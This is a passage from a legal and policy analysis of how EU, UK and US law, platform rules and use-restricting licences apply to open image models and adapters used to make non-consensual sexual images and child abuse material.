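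The introductory part of the European Union's regulation lists examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters and ways to report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. When a supplier learns that people are getting around its safeguards, it must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system, for example as an open-source release. The developer of an open model is therefore not exempt, but can hardly be expected to correct copies it cannot reach.

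The phrase "significant technical modification" is hard to apply to open models. Turning off a separate filter is so easy that it probably does not count as one, so a developer that publishes a model whose only protection is a removable filter may be breaking the law.

It is harder to say whether loading an adapter counts as a significant modification. Someone who finds a suitable file can download and load it in a few minutes, without training anything. If this is not a significant modification, developers are responsible for preventing something that no known safeguard in the weights reliably prevents. If it is, they have no responsibility under the ban for one of the most common ways of making these pictures. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so this may become clearer.

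It is also uncertain how the ban applies to someone who publishes only an adapter. The law refers to AI systems, and an adapter does nothing until a user combines it with a base model. An adapter's purpose is obvious if it is advertised for making nude pictures of a particular woman, but not if it only reproduces her face, even though a user can add a second adapter for sexual content.

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The definition includes information in electronic form, which should cover an adapter on its own. For sexual images of adults, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in 2026 that a British ban on distributing nudification tools had passed into law but had not yet been implemented.

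The United States has no explicit federal ban on distributing such tools, but some states have passed their own laws. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Because the intent must be "sole", the law is hard to use against a general model, or against an adapter that its maker can plausibly present as a fan's tribute. California lets people sue those who run services for making deepfake pornography, as well as companies that knowingly keep such services running.

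### Authorised testing

Testing whether a model can produce abuse material may be a crime. The British legislation therefore lets the government authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations to run such tests under set conditions. In principle, an authorised tester could find out how well a safeguard works without using harmless substitutes.

The EU leaves more to its member states. Its ban does not apply where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning that the person had a lawful reason for the act. The regulation lists police investigations and safety testing as examples but does not create the defence, so a tester in a country without one could still face prosecution. Kale and colleagues note that deliberately generating the material for a test is illegal in the United States.

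None of these arrangements helps an independent researcher who has neither authorisation nor a recognised defence. A small number of approved organisations would therefore have to run the tests of modified models that developers have mostly failed to run.

### Hosting platforms

Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model on a public repository is the developer who uploaded it, not the company that runs the repository. Hugging Face and Civitai therefore do not take on a provider's duties for general-purpose models merely by storing other people's files.

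The first steps to enforce the EU ban nevertheless concerned distribution. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), on the day the ban took effect the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop "nudification" apps from spreading and to keep users, including minors, from downloading them. The Commission sent these requests for information under a different law, the Digital Services Act, and they do not mean that it has found a breach. The newspaper listed no model-sharing site among the recipients.

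Violating the ban can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, and people can complain to them or go directly to court. But UA.News reports that when the ban began, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed their regulators, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. A German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still accessible in the EU that day. One day is too short to judge the ban, but these sites were easy to find and their operators had known for months that it was coming.

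In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic computer-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms that mainly carry users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties.

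The Act's removal duty covers pictures, but it does not clearly cover an adapter, which is a file of numbers. A woman who finds an adapter made to depict her on a hosting platform could demand the removal of explicit sample pictures displayed beside it. The platform could then comply fully by removing those pictures and still distribute the adapter, which lets anyone make new ones.

Whether it does so depends largely on the platform's own policy. Transformer found one Hugging Face account with more than a dozen adapters explicitly intended for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, although Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content created without consent. None of the files had an age restriction.

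Authorities have put more pressure on companies that run a model themselves. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* reports that 37 US state attorneys general took action over Grok's sexual images, two British regulators opened investigations, and French prosecutors searched X's offices. All of them were dealing with a known company that could change what the model did for every user, but there is no such company to target when a variant runs on thousands of home computers.

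The EU's rules on marking generated content have a similar limitation, because people who run a model themselves can switch the marking off. The rules require generative systems to mark their outputs in a form that software can read, and since 2 December 2026 this has also applied to systems that were already on the market, as William Fry explains.

### What a licence can forbid

A developer can use a licence to forbid things that the law allows. The first Stable Diffusion licence, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, lets anyone use, change and sell the model but prohibits certain uses, including breaking the law, exploiting minors and harassing people. Such licences are called use-restricting or "responsible AI" licences.

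Anyone who shares Stable Diffusion or a variant of it must impose the licence's restrictions on whoever receives it. The licence's definition of a variant includes a new model trained to imitate the original's outputs. If a hobbyist fine-tunes the model and a company merges the result with another variant, the company's customers should still be bound by the original restrictions. But this depends on everyone in the chain passing the restrictions on, and someone who re-uploads a file as "Test model" is unlikely to attach the right licence.

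It is not settled whether such a licence binds someone who gets the model from a third party without agreeing to the terms. A contract binds the people who agreed to it. Copyright could reach further, because someone who copies a protected work without permission infringes it even if they never saw the licence. But copyright generally protects human creative choices, and an automated training process sets the numbers in a weights file. If courts decide that weights are not protected, a person who never accepted the terms may have no obligations to the developer.

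The same doubt affects people who make variants. The creators whom Kang and colleagues interviewed wanted secure legal ownership of their models, but had usually built them from other people's weights and pictures. A creator who adds only a small adapter may struggle to show exactly what they own.

Developers do not appear to have won any well-known court case over a forbidden use of an image model. They would first have to learn about the use, identify the user and show that the pictures came from their model. A company also has little to gain from suing a hobbyist who cannot pay damages.

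Licences have more effect on businesses, which have money to lose and lawyers who read the terms. In June 2024, Civitai temporarily banned all models based on Stable Diffusion 3 because it was unsure what rights the licence gave Stability AI over users' variants. Stability AI published more permissive terms the following month. The licence changed the behaviour of a whole platform without a lawsuit, although the dispute was about commercial rights rather than abuse.

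### People who use a model privately

Much of this law does not apply to someone who downloads a model, trains it at home and shares nothing. The AI Act exempts individuals from its duties for users when their activity is purely personal and non-professional. The EU ban on use therefore applies to a business that makes forbidden pictures, but generally not to a private person who makes them at home.

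Criminal law can still apply to that person. As Transformer notes, creating sexual images of someone without consent is a crime in the United Kingdom and in some US states, even if the maker never shares them. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise making and then publishing such images, but lets each country decide whether to criminalise making them without publishing them.

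| Rule | Does it reach an anonymous person working offline? |
|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | No, if the person does not supply a model to others |
| EU ban on systems for intimate images and abuse material | Generally not, if the use is purely personal |
| UK offence covering tools for child abuse images | Yes, because possession is enough |
| UK offence of creating intimate images of adults | Yes |
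| US Take It Down Act | Not until the person publishes an image or threatens to |
| State laws in the US | Yes in states that criminalise creation |
| Use-restricting licence | Only if the person accepted it or copyright protects the weights |

The table shows who is liable, not who is likely to be caught. For images of adults, the victim is usually the person who reports the crime, and a victim who never sees the pictures doesn't know there is anything to report. The DEFIANCE Act, a US bill that the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims sue over such images but has the same limitation.

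Child sexual abuse material is illegal to produce or possess in all of these places, but American law may have a gap for fully synthetic images. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene pictures of children that a man had allegedly made with Stable Diffusion. The judge held that the US constitution protected private possession of such pictures at home when no real child was involved. The charges of producing and distributing them remained, and the government appealed the dismissal. Investigators had found the man only because Instagram reported his account for allegedly sending some of the pictures to a teenager.
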